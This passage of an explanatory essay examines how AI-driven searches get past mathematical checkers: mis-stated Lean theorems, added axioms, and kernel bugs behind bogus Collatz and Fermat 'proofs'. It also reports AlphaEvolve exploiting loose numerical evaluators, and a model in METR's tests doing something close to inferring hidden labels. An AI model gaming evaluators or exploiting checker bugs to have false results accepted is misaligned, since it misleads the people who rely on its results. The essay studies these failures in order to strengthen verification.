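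In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example by altering Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version requires only that the sum of the primes minus the even number equal zero. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the altered version for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted a proof of this version.

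Mismatches also occur without any intent to deceive. Xena counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covers more, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

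Checking a statement can also be a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. By contrast, one of OpenAI's major results on the Riemann zeta function has a nine-line statement that uses the standard library's definition. Leech and colleagues think this leaves "little room for rigging".

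A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. The paper also shows that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the text's ambiguities is harder than any computable problem. But if the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if the written argument has a hole. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to know whether the written argument works.

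### Added axioms and bugs

A proof can also pass because it assumes too much. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all build, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Two of the tricks add an axiom or leave a placeholder where the proof should be, and a standard command that lists a theorem's assumptions exposes both. Three others change a definition or a type and pass every kernel check, so a reader has to spot them in the definitions.

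A false proof of a correctly stated theorem can get past the kernel only through a software bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain parts of a definition. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error, but the proof used code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug there.

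Such a bug lets Lean prove a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction. One exploit therefore works on every problem, including those that have no valid solution. For example, if the Collatz conjecture is true, any accepted disproof of it must lie in the gap.

AI models helped people find several of these bugs. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before the Collatz case. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that used a bug in how Lean handles text, outside the kernel. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. More capable searchers can therefore find gaps even in a proof checker, which supports the weakest form of the claim. Developers fix each bug once they know about it, so the checker doesn't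 stay the same for long.

Experts disagree about how much protection independent checkers add. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which criticises Lean's design, knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search at OpenAI had found several more kernel bugs, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch a false proof in ordinary use.

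By October, Lean included a kernel with a proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler could still introduce errors, so Lean also includes a version of the kernel in another programming language. A bug in one compiler is very unlikely to occur in the other.

### AlphaEvolve and numerical evaluators

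AI systems can also search for mathematical objects instead of proofs, often with much weaker checkers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, describes work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs that construct such objects. The system keeps the programs whose results score best. A person supplies the evaluator that computes the score. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

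AlphaEvolve was good at finding loopholes in loosely written evaluators. In one geometry problem, it had to arrange points so that certain distances were equal. The evaluator accepted distances that matched to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many points in almost the same place, which made the differences between the distances too small to register.

Checking a condition only at sample points leaves a similar loophole. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function cos(2000πx) equals 1 at each of these points, but −1 halfway between them.

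The mathematicians could close such gaps with exact arithmetic, or by giving each object the worst score that rounding error would allow. The second method may undervalue an object but won't overvalue it. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve's searches rediscovered most of the best-known constructions across 67 problems and improved several.

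### Gap size, feedback and access

Strong searches ran against both Lean and AlphaEvolve's evaluators, so the size of the gap probably explains much of the difference between them. A correct kernel has no gap for the stated theorem, while a rounding tolerance can let through an unlimited number of false solutions. Gap size also mattered on Kaggle, where the problems were concentrated in the competitions with little test data. Similarly, PHP's larger test suite let through a smaller share of wrong patches.

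A checker can have a large gap that nobody exploits. An exact accuracy score on 50,000 items carries up to 15.6 bits of information, so 10,000 scores could carry about 156,000 bits, roughly three times the 50,000 needed to record a yes-or-no label for every item. But researchers mostly used the scores to choose between methods trained on other data. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, revised its constructions directly against the evaluator, with no separate data to keep it on the intended problem, so any error that raised the score could shape the next attempt.

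Isolating a checker also helps, because it keeps a searcher from interfering with the checker, but it doesn't stop the checker from wrongly accepting a solution. Of the two kernel bugs of July 2026, Hulin's worked only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean, it didn't affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The Collatz bug was in the checking rules themselves, so according to Lean it could get past comparator as well.

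The good record of reused test sets may not carry over to AI agents. It depended partly on researchers not using their scores to work out the hidden labels, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did something close to that in METR's tests.
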